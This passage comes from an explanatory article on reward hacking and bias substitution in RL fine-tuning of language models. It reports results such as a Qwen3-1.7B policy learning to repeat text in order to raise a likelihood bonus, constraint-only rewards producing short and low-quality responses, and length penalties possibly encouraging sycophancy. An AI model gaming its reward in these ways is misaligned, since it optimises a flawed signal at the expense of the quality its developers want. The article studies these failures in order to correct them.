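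Removing one bias should therefore be enough if the reward has no other flaw that the policy can easily exploit, and if length is unrelated to quality in the policy's answers. Checking the final answer nearly meets the first condition, since it gives no credit for confident wording. But a length term can still lead the policy to guess or to answer without reasoning.

Penalizing one flaw doesn't always measurably increase another that is correlated with it. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no significant change in how often the policy dropped a right answer when challenged. That is a different form of sycophancy,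 so the two results don't contradict each other.

### A bonus for likely text

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of a new shortcut. Its tasks combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A reward based only on these checks ignores whether the response answers the request. Across five model settings, training on this reward raised the share of prompts where the response met every constraint from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a language model judge's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

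The researchers traced the problem to a missing term. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The program checks the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints. The second factor is how likely the response would be if the request had no constraints. To restore it, they added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy from before training assigns to the response given the request alone.

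With this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Mean length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The share of two-token sequences that were unique within a response dropped from 0.71 to 0.18. Repetition raises the bonus because repeated text is easy to predict. If 100 ordinary tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5 and the policy adds 200 repeated ones that average −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.57. RLPR also rewards token probabilities, but it scores the tokens of a stored answer, which the policy can't replace with more predictable text.

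The incentive was small. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which raised the bonus from about 0.02 to 0.05, while a response that meets all the constraints gets a full point. But when every response in a GRPO group meets the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus.

### A target range instead of a maximum

The researchers' alternative, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a response for being likely enough and never for being as likely as possible. Before training, the policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and another without them. Their average log-probabilities given the request alone, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, normally set the lower and upper bounds:

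- Below $\ell_0$, the response gets only the reward for meeting constraints.
- Between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, it gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above $\ell_1$, it gets nothing.

The table compares the rewards on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
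| With likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The constraint reward produced responses that were too short, and the likelihood bonus produced responses that were far too long. Quality was similarly poor in both cases. Both bounds are necessary because responses shrink to 106 tokens without the lower one, and they grow and decline in quality without the upper one.

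On this model, CALIF keeps only about a third of the constraint reward's improvement in meeting constraints, and across all five settings it keeps about 43%. A stronger KL penalty is a worse compromise. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to preserve quality on Qwen3-1.7B, only 23.0% of responses met the constraints. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the constraint reward.

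The upper bound can punish good responses. If a policy answered as it would without constraints, half of its responses would exceed a bound set by one such response, though most of these would probably fail the constraints anyway. Bounds based on eight samples gave similar results. The comparison of the likelihood bonus with CALIF covers one small model, and none of the experiments tests whether a target range would protect mathematical reasoning.

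### What a debiasing study has to measure

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only after the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other biases to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on policy quality. The review is not fully independent of the paper with the evidence on overshoot, since Daniel Fein and Max Lamparth are authors of both.

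A study needs to test for bias in both directions, within each prompt and separately for each reward model. Testing a correction at partial strength can also help show why it failed. If the policy improves at half strength but gets worse at full strength, the correction is too strong. If the policy gets worse at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful.

The same measurements need to be repeated after best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, ideally with two different starting policies. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For reasoning tasks, repetition and overlap with reference solutions should be tracked too. Yoon and colleagues' likelihood bonus raised the quantity it targeted, and the failure showed only in the length, repetition and quality of the trained policy's responses.

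Studies should also report the spread of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging reduced the average score gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2 in one Skywork model, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than a point in all three models. In PPO without reward scaling, shrinking the gap this much acts like making the KL penalty almost four times as strong. The policy may then look less biased only because it has changed less during training.
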